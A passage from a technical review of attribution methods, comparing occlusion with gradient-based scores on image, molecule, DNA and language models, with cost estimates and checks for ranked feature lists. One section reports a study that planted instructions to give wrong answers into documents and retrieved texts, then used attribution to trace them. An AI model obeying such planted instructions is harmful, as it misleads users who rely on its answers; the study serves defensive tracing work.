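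I(C; M) = H(M) − H(M | C).

H(M) is the uncertainty about which pixels the mask M hides, and H(M | C) is the uncertainty that remains once the class C is known. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a ranking leads to hiding the left half of every cat picture and the right half of every dog picture. The two masks are equally likely, so H(M) is 1 bit, and the class determines the mask, so H(M | C) is 0. The mask therefore carries 1 bit about the class, enough to identify it every time. A retrained model could reach 100% accuracy by checking which side is blank, and the ranking would then get the worst possible result even if the hidden halves had contained all the animals.

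Hiding squares on a fixed grid removes the outline, but the positions of the hidden squares can still depend on the class. Choosing the patch at random makes the mask independent of the class, so H(M | C) equals H(M) and the mutual information between mask and class is zero. Hesse and colleagues therefore hide random patches during fine-tuning and test every patch in turn.

An ordinary deletion curve is less affected by masks leaking information about the class, because the original model never trained on the masks and so couldn't learn what they reveal. However, it can still classify an image as a dog from the outline of the removed pixels.

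### Language models with a planted rule

All the tests so far infer the important features from what happens when part of the input is missing. Researchers can avoid this by training a model to follow a rule they chose. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to answer yes or no according to hidden decision trees. Each input described a car, a film or a request to an AI system using ten named fields, such as a car's price, colour and mileage. Each tree used one to four of these fields.

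Another language model then had to work out the rule. It saw ten inputs with the fine-tuned model's answers, plus the output of one interpretability tool run on those inputs. The score was how well the resulting rule predicted the fine-tuned model's answers to other inputs. Zhong and colleagues also measured how well the fields in the proposed rule matched the fields that really mattered, using F1, which penalises both wrong fields and missing ones. These are the averages for models with no training in explaining themselves:

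| Extra information | Accuracy on other inputs | F1 for the fields |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 73.6% |
| RelP (a gradient with modified rules for the backward pass) | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Logit lens (reads predictions from intermediate layers) | 74.6% | 62.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder (splits activations into labelled features) | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 60.2% |

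Gradient attribution was the only class of internal tool that consistently helped. It clearly improved identification of the fields but raised accuracy only slightly, and the 90% accuracy intervals for the plain gradient and for no extra information overlap. Accuracy also requires the right thresholds, such as a price above $50,000, and an attribution score gives little information about those.

Asking the fine-tuned model for its reasons worked even better (81.8%) if its training had included truthful explanations, but gave 73.1% if it had included false ones, worse than having only the ten examples. Gradients helped whether the explanations were truthful or false.

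The gradient score here measures sensitivity by summing the norm of the gradient at each token over the tokens in a field. A perfect decision tree would have a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the fine-tuned networks must approximate the trees smoothly enough for the slopes to be informative. On the car models, the gradient score separated fields in the rule from other fields with an average AUROC of 0.85. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen relevant field scores above a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

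Zhong and colleagues did not test plain occlusion. They also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours looking for better tools. When it proposed changing field values to see how the model's answer changed, they told it the rules didn't allow modified inputs. But they used such changes themselves to decide which fields mattered. They resampled each field 10,000 times with the others fixed, and counted it as relevant if the answer changed more than 1% of the time. This is close to occlusion with random replacement values, so the benchmark gives no reason to prefer gradients when occlusion is possible.

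The agent also needs to find the fields the rule uses in general, not just those that affect one prediction, so it combines scores from ten inputs. A field can be part of the rule without affecting a particular answer, for example when the other fields already determine that answer.

### Hand-built networks for molecules

Fine-tuning leaves some doubt about how a model computes its answer. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) removed that doubt by setting the weights of 14 networks by hand. Each network detects one motif, a particular arrangement of atoms and bonds, and outputs a positive value if a molecule contains it. The networks made no errors on millions of real molecules. A good attribution should rank the motif's atoms above all other atoms.

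Every network comes in two versions with different final steps. The first takes the largest value found at any atom. The second computes

1 − Π ReLU(1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is at least 1 if the motif is complete at atom i and 0 if it isn't, and Π multiplies the terms for all the atoms. A single complete motif brings the output to 1, where it stays. The average AUROCs were:

| Method | First version | Second version |
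|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Gradient × input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Absolute gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer learn a mask that should keep only the important part of the molecule. Both were near chance on almost every motif, so the gradient methods easily beat them on the first version of the network. On the second version, the two methods that use only the slope at the actual input fell to exactly chance, because the output saturates once the motif is complete and every gradient is zero. The two versions make the same yes-or-no decisions on every molecule in the validation set, yet gradient × input went from nearly perfect on the first to chance on the second.

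The first version has a different weakness. When a molecule contains the motif twice, taking the maximum passes the gradient to one copy and none to the other.

Matuszek and colleagues did not test plain occlusion, but we can predict how it would behave on the second version from the way the task is constructed. Setting an atom's features to zero has the same effect as deleting the atom, so the choice of baseline causes no problem. If the molecule contains one copy of the motif, removing any of its atoms changes the output from 1 to 0 and removing any other atom changes nothing, so occlusion would rank the atoms perfectly. If it contains two separate copies, removing any single atom leaves at least one copy intact, so every score is zero and the AUROC is 0.5. Shapley value sampling also removes atoms, but it averages over removals from many different subsets of atoms, so it can credit both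 copies.

Even integrated gradients made mistakes. In one molecule, a carbon outside the motif had no effect on the final answer but scored higher than some motif atoms. The carbon had influenced the output partway along the path from the baseline, and integrated gradients included that influence in its score. Matuszek and colleagues then built a network that passes redundant messages between neighbouring atoms without changing its decisions. On this network, integrated gradients still had an average AUROC of 0.97. But it ranked every motif atom above every atom outside the motif in only 7.6% of molecules, which is the more relevant figure for someone who needs a correct short list.

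They warn strongly against using the benchmark to declare one method better than another. Hand-built networks can show that a failure is possible and why it happens, but not how often it happens in trained networks.

### A language-model comparison that includes occlusion

Of these four comparisons from 2026, only *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues) tested plain occlusion. It compared occlusion with gradient × input, LIME, a gradient method that averages over points between a baseline and the input, and ReAgent, which swaps in plausible tokens. The tests used seven short prompts and six language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. The target output was the probability of the model's own reply.

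Their main interest was a new score for each token:

log [ P(reply | prompt) / P(reply | prompt with that token unknown) ].

This is occlusion with infill, averaged over the whole vocabulary, and it has the weakness shown by the "hot air balloons" example. Shilpika and colleagues found that tokens with scores near zero mostly had few plausible replacements, which they interpret as a sign of a well-trained model. But any predictable token would score near zero under this formula, whether or not the model used it.

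They used four measures. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a deletion curve test the top of the ranking. The fourth, infidelity, removes random groups of tokens and takes the average squared difference between the actual change in output and the change that the scores predict. Infidelity can favour a different method than a test that deletes one feature at a time. In the function with the redundant pair, integrated gradients does better if all seven groups of features are equally likely, with an infidelity of 3.6 against 7.1 for occlusion. If each random group contains only one feature, occlusion scores a perfect 0.

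Shilpika and colleagues conclude that their score was better than the others or close to them in most cases, but they draw no conclusion about occlusion versus gradients. Seven prompts would be too few to compare the two methods reliably, since one prompt with duplicated evidence could change the average. The AttriBoT experiments also include a gradient baseline, but the target there is leave-one-out, so the results can't be used to judge occlusion either.

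None of these results shows whether occlusion generally finds a better top five than gradients in a modern language model. Someone explaining one prediction can get a more relevant answer by testing the top-five list on that prediction.

### Checking one's own list

This check takes a little over a hundred runs of the model for each baseline:

1. Choose the list length k, the target output and a baseline before looking at the scores.
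2. Remove the top k features together and record the drop in the output.
3. Remove k features chosen at random and record the drop. Repeat this with 99 different random sets.
4. Remove the bottom k features and record the drop.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a second baseline.

The random sets should resemble the list in everything except importance. For example, they should contain long sentences if the list does. If the list is a compact block of image patches, a block of the same shape elsewhere in the image is a fairer control than scattered patches. A list that beats all 99 random sets is in the top 1% of the 100 sets, which is good evidence that the ranking is informative.

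Removing the lowest-ranked features is a way to check the ranking. With signed scores, these are the features that the method scores as evidence against the output, so removing them should raise the output or leave it about the same. With absolute scores, removing them should change the output very little. If removing the bottom k features lowers the output as much as removing the top k, the ranking has failed.

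For the three-sentence article about the bridge, the occlusion ranking is C, A, B. With k = 2 there are only three possible pairs, so no sampling is necessary:

| Sentences removed | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|
| Top two (C and A) | 0.8 |
| Average of all three pairs | 2.1 |
| Bottom two (A and B) | 4.9 |

The two top-ranked sentences do worse than an average pair, and the reversed ranking does six times better than the original. Each occlusion score is correct, but the ranking is a poor guide to which two sentences matter most together. The same ranking would have received a perfect score on a test that deletes one sentence at a time.

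If occlusion and a gradient method give different lists, you can remove the features in each list separately and compare the drops at every length from 1 to k. At length 1, occlusion's drop is always at least as large when the test uses occlusion's own baseline, which is one reason for the second baseline. Over many inputs, counting how often each list gives the larger drop is safer than averaging the drops, because a few inputs with very large drops can dominate an average. To test sufficiency, you can keep only the listed features instead of removing them, and compare the result with random and reversed lists in the same way.

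Another check starts with all k listed features removed and takes k extra runs, each with one feature restored and the others still removed. If restoring a feature doesn't change the output, removing only the other features would have caused the same drop, so that feature's place on the list could go to another.

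## What each method costs and how to make occlusion cheaper

Checking a short list of features takes about a hundred runs of the model, but producing the list by occlusion can take tens of thousands. With n features, occlusion needs n + 1 forward passes, one on the intact input and one with each feature removed. Gradient × input needs one forward and one backward pass, and integrated gradients needs one of each per step. The *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* for Captum, a software library for attribution, gives the same count for integrated gradients.

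### Counting passes for an image and a prompt

A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, or 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. For text, take an invented prompt of 20,000 tokens in 800 sentences of equal length. Computing derivatives for the input alone takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so this table counts each forward and backward pair as two passes:

| Method | Image by pixel | Image by patch | Prompt by token | Prompt by sentence |
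|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 50,177 | 197 | 20,001 | 801 |
| Gradient × input | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Integrated gradients, 500 steps | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Larger features reduce the compute needed for occlusion but not for the gradient methods, which score every pixel or token anyway and then add up the scores. Occlusion takes less compute than integrated gradients when the number of features is less than about twice the number of integration steps. Integrated gradients needs around 500 steps on some language models, so occluding all 800 sentences would take less compute for those models. Overlapping windows increase the compute for occlusion, since moving a 16-pixel window 8 pixels at a time gives 27 × 27 = 729 positions instead of 196.

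For text, the cost of occlusion grows with the square of the length. A prompt twice as long has twice as many sentences to remove, and each pass takes at least twice as long. Liu and colleagues estimate the cost as

2PT · n(n − 1)

arithmetic operations, where P is the number of parameters in the model and T is the number of tokens per sentence. They leave out the pass on the intact input, because the model already does that work when it writes the reply. For a model with 70 billion parameters, removing each of the 800 sentences takes about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, around 400 times as many as gradient × input.

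### Batching, memory and access

The removals don't depend on one another, so a GPU can process many of them at once. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which removes components inside a language model, counts ⌈M/B⌉ passes for M removals in batches of B. By the same formula, batches of 64 take four passes for the 196 patches and 784 for the 50,176 pixels. Batching reduces the running time but not the amount of computation, so it helps most when a single input leaves much of the GPU idle. A 20,000-token prompt probably keeps the GPU busy on its own. The steps of integrated gradients can also run in batches.

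Running a backward pass takes more memory than running a forward pass alone. In a plain forward pass, the software can discard each layer's values once the next layer has used them, but backpropagation needs them later. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026), computing gradients took more GPU memory than plain evaluation, even with smaller batches. An analyst who runs out of memory can process fewer steps at a time, or discard some intermediate values and recompute them during the backward pass. A model that barely fits in memory for occlusion may still be too large for gradients.

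Gradients also require access to the model's internals, but many commercial models are available only through an interface that returns text and sometimes log-probabilities. Occlusion works as usual if the interface gives the log-probability of a reply that the analyst supplies. If it returns only text, *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compares each new reply with the original using BLEU, a measure of how many words and phrases two texts share. This takes longer, because the model has to write a new reply after every removal, and it misses smaller effects. For example, a model that always gives its most probable reply would still answer "1932" without sentence C of the bridge article, so C would score zero.

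Commercial APIs usually charge by the token. Removing each of the 800 sentences in turn means sending about 16 million tokens, which would cost $16 at an assumed price of $1 per million. Removing each token in turn would cost $400.

### Measured running times

Occlusion can be fast on a small model. In *The Dark Regulome*, Baranwal, Baranwal and Tandon (2026) made 30,448 removals in about 90 minutes on one A6000 GPU, or between five and six per second. They were looking for stretches of non-coding DNA that affect a model's predictions near the starting points of 92 genes. The model, Caduceus-Ph, has only 7.7 million parameters but reads 131,072 DNA bases at a time. For each removal, they replaced a stretch with a symbol for unknown bases and measured the change in the average log-likelihood of the bases within 10,000 positions of the gene's start.

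The run was short because the features were large, with only about 331 stretches to remove per gene. Occluding every base separately would have taken about 12 million removals, or 25 days at the same speed. Integrated gradients with 20 steps scored every base for 32 of the genes in about 12 minutes. It took 23 seconds per gene, compared with 59 for occlusion. Based on the number of passes, the difference should have been about eightfold. The comparison somewhat favors occlusion, which used 16-bit numbers and four parallel jobs, while integrated gradients used 32-bit numbers. Integrated gradients also needed about 30 GB of memory, or 15 GB if we halve it to allow for the 32-bit numbers, compared with about 1.7 GB for each occlusion job.

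In the same experiment, longer stretches of DNA had larger effects, and dividing the scores by length reduced a twelvefold difference between types of DNA to 2.5%. Occluding sentences of very different lengths could have the same problem, so it is worth checking whether the ranking mostly reflects length.

Wang and colleagues timed occlusion and a gradient method on a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. In three datasets of long documents, they planted in each document five copies of an instruction to give a wrong answer, then split the document into 100-word passages. In three other datasets, they planted five false texts per question in a collection, and a search system retrieved 50 texts from it. They used each method to identify the passages responsible for the wrong answer. Precision is the share of the identified passages that contained planted text.

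| Dataset | Gradient: precision | Gradient: seconds | Occlusion: precision | Occlusion: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (long documents) | 0.06 | 8.8 | 0.17 | 192.1 |
| NarrativeQA (long documents) | 0.05 | 10.8 | 0.21 | 464.4 |
| QMSum (long documents) | 0.08 | 6.6 | 0.19 | 181.5 |
| NQ (retrieved texts) | 0.11 | 1.7 | 0.24 | 32.5 |
| HotpotQA (retrieved texts) | 0.33 | 1.6 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
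| MS-MARCO (retrieved texts) | 0.13 | 1.1 | 0.34 | 18.8 |

Occlusion took 17 to 43 times as long as gradient attribution and had higher precision on five of the six datasets, but neither method did well. Planting the same instruction five times creates duplicate evidence, the worst case for occlusion, so its precision on ordinary documents could be much higher. The gradient score was the sum of the absolute derivatives in each passage, so these results don't show how well gradient × input would do.

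A simpler test, running the model on each passage alone, did far better on the long documents. It had a precision of 0.94 on MuSiQue and took 4.2 seconds, less than the gradient method. It is fast because each run contains only 100 words of context, and accurate because each planted instruction can produce the wrong answer by itself. It fails when the answer depends on two passages together. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one passage says Alice is taller than Bob, another says Bob is taller than Charlie, and the model needs both to work out that Alice is taller than Charlie.

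Pass counts predict these times only roughly. The NarrativeQA documents have about 184 passages each, so occlusion should take about 93 times as long as the gradient method, but it took 43 times as long. Each gradient run evidently took longer than two forward passes, perhaps because of its memory use. Pass counts predict the ratio better when neither method needs a backward pass. Cheng and colleagues found that occlusion took 33 to 36 times as long as their single-pass method on documents with about 37 features, for which occlusion needs 38 passes.

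### AttriBoT's four shortcuts

AttriBoT reduces the computation that occlusion needs for language models. Liu and colleagues tested it on questions about supplied documents, mainly with a 70-billion-parameter (70B) version of Llama 3.1. The table applies their formulas to an invented document of 40 sentences in 10 equal paragraphs, about the size of an average example in their HotpotQA data.

| Shortcut | Theoretical speedup |
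|---|---|
| Reuse cached keys and values | 2× |
| Remove paragraphs first, then sentences from the top two | 3.75× |
| Score with an 8B model | 8.75× |
| Score with a 1B model | 70× |
| Score with an 8B model, then rescore the top 10 sentences with the 70B model | 5.8× |

**Cached keys and values.** At each attention layer, a transformer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which other tokens use to get information from it. In a model that reads from left to right, these vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it. Removing sentence 30 therefore leaves the keys and values of the first 29 sentences unchanged, so the model can reuse them and process only sentence 31 onward. Over all 40 removals, it processes 780 sentences instead of 1,560.

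The measured speedup was about 1.6×. The formula doesn't count the reply or any question placed after the document, which the model has to process again each time, and this probably explains part of the gap. The shortcut gives the same scores apart from rounding errors, so it is worth using whenever the model supports it. It doesn't work for models such as BERT, in which each token's representation also depends on the tokens after it.

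**Paragraphs before sentences.** This shortcut takes four steps:

1. Remove each paragraph in turn and record the drop in the reply's log-probability.
2. Keep the few paragraphs with the largest drops.
3. Join them into a shorter document.
4. Remove each sentence of the shorter document in turn.

In the 40-sentence example, the model processes 360 sentences in the first step and 56 in the last, instead of 1,560. For long documents, the speedup approaches the number of sentences per paragraph.

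The method assumes that the effect of removing a paragraph is about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences on its own. On HotpotQA, the correlation between the two was 0.97. But many paragraphs in that dataset are irrelevant by design, so a few relevant ones with large scores could account for much of the correlation.

The shortcut fails when different paragraphs repeat the same evidence. Removing any one of them changes little, so the analyst may discard them all. If the analyst keeps just one, its score changes and the others are left off the list. Suppose the three sentences of the bridge article are in separate paragraphs, and we keep the top two, C and A. Removing A from the shortened article lowers the log-probability by 4.8, compared with 0.2 in the full article, because B is no longer there to supply the year. The larger drop is a correct sign that A contains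 important evidence, but it isn't A's occlusion score for the full article, and B is missing from the list. Liu and colleagues recommend removing duplicate text before starting.

Repetition within a paragraph does less harm, because removing the paragraph removes every copy. But a paragraph can score near zero if one sentence supports the reply and another counts against it by the same amount. The analyst would then discard both sentences, even though each has a large effect.

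The large model writes the reply, and **a smaller model** from the same family calculates how probable that exact reply is with and without each sentence. The smaller model doesn't need to be able to write the reply. On HotpotQA, the correlation with the 70B model's scores was 0.94 for an 8B model and 0.88 for a 1B model. Using a small model from another family made the results somewhat worse.

This shortcut can mislead when the two models learned different facts in training. If the 70B model learned the bridge's opening year and the 1B model didn't, only the small model needs the article. It would give a high score to a sentence that the large model doesn't need.

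**Pruning with the smaller model.** The small model scores every sentence, the analyst shortlists the highest-scoring ones, and the large model scores those again in a document that contains nothing else. When Liu and colleagues kept the 8B model's top 10, the shortlist included 85% of the sentences that had unusually high scores under the 70B model. The large model can't recover the other 15% because they are no longer in the document. Shortening the document also changes the scores of duplicated evidence, as it does when the analyst removes paragraphs first.

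Combining caching, removing paragraphs first and using a 1B model would in theory give a speedup of 2 × 3.75 × 70 = 525× on the 40-sentence document. Liu and colleagues achieved speedups of more than 300×, which made attribution about 30 times faster than writing the reply. For questions that depend on a small part of the document, they suggest keeping three to five paragraphs or sentences.

### How well the shortcuts find the top sentences

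Liu and colleagues judge an approximation by whether it ranks the few most important sentences near the top. To identify those sentences, they compute exact occlusion scores with the large model and test whether the highest score is an outlier, meaning too many standard deviations above the mean to be ordinary variation. If it is, they set it aside and test the next highest, and so on.

Finally, they rank the sentences by their approximate scores and calculate the average precision. For each outlier, they calculate the share of sentences from the top of the ranking down to that outlier that are outliers, then average these shares. If the only two outliers rank first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 0.75.

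This measure suits a short list because it ignores how the unimportant sentences are ranked, but it penalises a method that gives high scores to duplicated evidence.

The gradient baseline in the AttriBoT paper takes the norm of the gradient across each sentence's token embeddings, using one forward and one backward pass through the large model. On all three datasets, neither this baseline nor any other was both faster and more accurate than AttriBoT. The only exception was a baseline that adds up attention weights, with a 72B Qwen model.

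Dozens of removals can take less compute than a single gradient if they run on a much smaller model. Occluding 41 sentences with a 1B model takes less than a third of the arithmetic of one forward and backward pass through a 70B model. A gradient run on the 1B model would take even less, so much of the saving comes from the smaller model. Gradient × input would also be a fairer comparison for occlusion than the gradient norm.

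### Paying the cost in advance

Other methods avoid removing every feature separately. An analyst can use gradients to choose which features to occlude, or fit a simple surrogate model to the results of many random removals. If the model meets a stability condition, the number of runs required for the sketching method of Liaw and colleagues doesn't grow with n.

Training a model to predict the occlusion scores may save time when there are many documents to explain. Cheng and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict them from the attention weights of the model being explained, using 44,747 questions about documents with around eight features each. Computing the scores for training took roughly 400,000 forward passes. The trained probe adds only 2% to 7% to the model's normal running time. On documents with 37 features, it saves about 37 passes per document, so it saves more passes than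 training used after about 11,000 documents, or sooner if we allow for the training documents being shorter. For a single prediction, it saves time only if someone has already trained a probe for that model.

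## Using gradients to shortlist features for occlusion

For a single prediction, an analyst can get much of the saving without training anything, by using one gradient to choose which features to occlude:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards once, and compute gradient × input for every feature.
2. Keep the m features with the largest absolute scores.
3. Occlude each of those features in turn, leaving the rest of the input intact.
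4. Rank them by their occlusion scores.

Step 2 uses absolute values because gradient methods often get the sign wrong, and step 3 corrects it. Unlike AttriBoT's pruning, the procedure keeps all the other features in the input, so the scores on the final list are exact occlusion scores for the full input.

These are the costs for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a shortlist of 50, counting a forward and a backward pass as one each:

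| Procedure | Passes |
|---|---|
| Occlude every token | 1,001 |
| Gradient × input, then occlude 50 tokens | 52 |
| The same, plus the two checks described below | 103 |
| Integrated gradients with 50 steps, then occlude 50 tokens | 151 |

The shortlist makes occlusion about 19 times cheaper, or about 10 times with the checks.

### Finding what the shortlist missed

A feature that scores too high in step 1 wastes one run, because occlusion then shows that it doesn't matter, but one that scores too low never reaches step 3, so no later step can correct the mistake. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) make this point in *AtP* about components inside language models, which they ranked with the same two stages.

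Saturation causes the worst misses, because a saturated feature can have a gradient of zero and tie for last place. Shortlisting by integrated gradients would usually include such a feature, but would take about three times as much compute. Integrated gradients wouldn't help with redundant features, because step 4 ranks by occlusion and would put them at the bottom again.

Comparing the gradient and occlusion rankings can help show whether a shortlist of 50 was long enough. If the features with the highest occlusion scores were also near the top of the gradient ranking, it probably was. If one of them was 48th, there may be others just below the cutoff, and it is worth occluding the next 50.

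An analyst can also check the shortlist by occluding a random sample of the features left out. If the analyst samples 50 of the remaining 950 and one scores higher than the fifth feature on the list, that suggests around 19 of the 950 would. Finding no such feature is less informative, because a sample of 50 would include at least one of 20 missed features about two times in three, but would include a single missed feature only 5% of the time.

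Removing all 950 features outside the shortlist at once takes one run and includes every missed feature. If the output hardly changes, the shortlist is sufficient to preserve it. However, the effect of a missed feature could still be canceled by another with the opposite effect, and an input missing 95% of its tokens is unlike anything in the training data. If the output falls a lot, the analyst can remove each half of the 950 separately, continue with the half that causes the larger drop, and keep halving until a single dominant feature is found, which takes about 20 runs. If the drop disappears when the group is split, the evidence is probably spread across several features or duplicated.

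Kramár and colleagues use a more formal check, in which they remove many random subsets of the components outside the shortlist. For each component, they compare the average effect of removing subsets that contain it with the average effect of removing subsets that don't. If effects roughly add up, the difference estimates the effect of removing that component alone, and each run provides information about every component. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the largest effect outside the shortlist. In one experiment with 1,024 shortlisted components, this limit settled at the largest missed effect fairly early. In another, where they had missed nothing large, it kept falling as they added runs. The check is less reliable when there is a lot of redundancy, because it depends on effects adding up.

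### The gradient as the first term of a series

How much a shortlist misses depends on how well gradient × input approximates occlusion. Let δ = bᵢ − xᵢ be the change that takes feature i to its baseline. If the model is smooth, Taylor's theorem gives

f(x with feature i removed) − f(x) = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

The left side is the occlusion score with its sign reversed. On the right, g is the gradient for feature i, so g·δ is gradient × input, also with its sign reversed. H is the matrix of second derivatives for that feature, and the term containing it accounts for how the slope changes between the input and the baseline. If the feature is a single number, this term is half the second derivative times δ².

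For f = x² at x = 3 with a zero baseline, the gradient term is −18 and the curvature term is +9. They add up to −9, which is exactly the change in the output. Saturation is harder to correct. The function tanh(x) rises steeply from 0 and flattens out near 1. At x = 3, again with a zero baseline, the estimates are:

| Estimate | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Gradient term | −0.03 |
| Gradient and curvature terms | −0.12 |
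| Both terms, recomputed at the start of each of two equal steps | −0.68 |
| Both terms, recomputed at the start of each of five equal steps | −0.98 |
| Actual removal | −1.00 |

Adding the curvature term makes the estimate four times as large, but the estimate is still only 12% of the true change. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, the curvature term is zero almost everywhere, so the remainder contains the whole error.

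Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use the curvature term as a correction for components of language models, with one step or several. They also turn it into a reliability score:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g·δ|.

A score well below 1 means the curvature term is small compared with the gradient estimate, while a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the tanh example, R is 3, which correctly indicates that the gradient estimate is unreliable, even though the one-step correction is poor.

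They prove that if the curvature doesn't change too abruptly, the remainder is at most proportional to the cube of the length of δ, and that splitting the move into K steps divides this limit by K². Removing a whole word or image patch is a large change, so its effect is hard to estimate from gradients.

The correction is rarely worth computing for an input feature. Software can compute Hδ without building the matrix H by differentiating g·δ, but this takes one forward and two backward passes per feature. Occluding the feature takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer, so the series is more useful for explaining when gradients fail than for correcting them.

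### Tests on components inside language models

Most direct tests of the gradient term score internal components of language models, such as attention heads and neurons, rather than inputs. Activation patching replaces a component's value with its value on a contrasting prompt, for example one that mentions Beijing instead of Barcelona, and measures the change in the output. This is occlusion where the feature is a component and the baseline comes from the other prompt. Attribution patching uses g·δ to estimate this change for every component at once, with two forward passes and one backward pass.

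In an early comparison, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found only weak agreement between the two methods. They studied the connections between components in a small transformer that completes Python documentation. The gradient estimates explained 27% of the variance in the real effects (R² = 0.27), a correlation of about 0.52. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they took to mean that gradients overstate effects about twofold. The slope is weak evidence for that, because two sets of scores with the same spread and a correlation of 0.52 would give a slope of 0.52 even if neither set was larger overall. Their better evidence is a group of outliers for which the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the gradient overstated the total change.

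Gradient scores were still useful for choosing connections. On two of three tasks, they were better than an automated search based on real patching at recovering the connections that earlier researchers had identified by hand. On the documentation task, Syed and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring connections and then ran the patching search on the rest. This worked better than gradients alone, which supports the two-stage procedure.

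Kramár and colleagues traced many of the important misses to two causes. One is saturated attention. An attention head gives each token a weight between 0 and 1, using a function that flattens at both ends. If a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, a slight change to its query (the vector that determines which tokens it attends to) hardly changes the weights, although replacing the query might change them a lot. Their fix recomputes the attention weights with the replacement query and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less than two extra forward passes for all the heads together.

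The other cause is cancellation. A component can raise the output directly and lower it through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4, for a true total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimate is 5 − 5 = 0, and the component falls to the bottom of the ranking. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute estimates. They call the method with both fixes AtP∗. The second fix helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, but such averaging isn't possible when explaining a single prediction.

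An analyst could apply the layer-blocking fix to input tokens without modification, using 32 extra backward passes in a 32-layer model. The attention fix is harder to apply to input tokens because each token affects the attention in every layer, and recomputing one set of weights corrects only one layer.

Zhang and Wang measured how much their correction reduces the error. In the table's "names" task, the model must work out who received something. In "years", it must give a year later than a given one, and in "facts", it must recall facts. The error is the average absolute error on the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects.

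| Task | Model | Gradient only | With curvature, one step | With curvature, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Names | Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Names | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Names | Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Names | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Years | GPT-2 | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
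| Years | Pythia-410M | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| Years | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – |
| Years | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – |
| Facts | Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Facts | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Facts | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Facts | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Facts | Gemma-2-9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

One step of correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 rows. In the remaining row, names on Pythia-410M, it more than doubled the error because the replacement was too far from the original value for one expansion to approximate well. Five steps brought the error below the gradient's.

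The factual results are odd. These integrated gradients move one component at a time, so with enough steps they should equal the real effect exactly, because that effect, like occlusion, is an average slope times a distance. The five-step correction should converge to the same value. Yet on Pythia-410M both have errors of about 64%, within half a percentage point of each other. This suggests that most of the remaining error isn't due to curvature. Perhaps the estimates and the real interventions differ in some other way.

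On Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a reliability score R above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. On GPT-2, Zhang and Wang report that correcting only flagged components gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. This figure seems to leave out computing the scores, since the formula for R contains the same curvature term as the correction. They compare their computation with that of integrated gradients, which take more passes for each component. Actually patching a flagged component would take fewer passes than either the correction or integrated gradients.

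One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by real effect but only 27th by gradient, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its reliability score of 1.32 correctly flagged it, and the curvature correction moved it up to 12th. A gradient shortlist of 20 heads would have missed this head, but a shortlist of 30, followed by real patching, would have ranked it correctly without the correction.

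### How well gradients predict mutations

In genomics, gradient estimates can be tested directly against occlusion on inputs. In silico mutagenesis changes one base of a DNA or RNA sequence at a time, so it is occlusion with another base as the baseline. Each position has three possible substitutions, so a sequence of 1,200 bases takes 3,600 runs. A gradient can estimate the effects of all these substitutions from one forward and one backward pass. The estimate for changing an A to a G is the derivative for G at that position minus the derivative for A.

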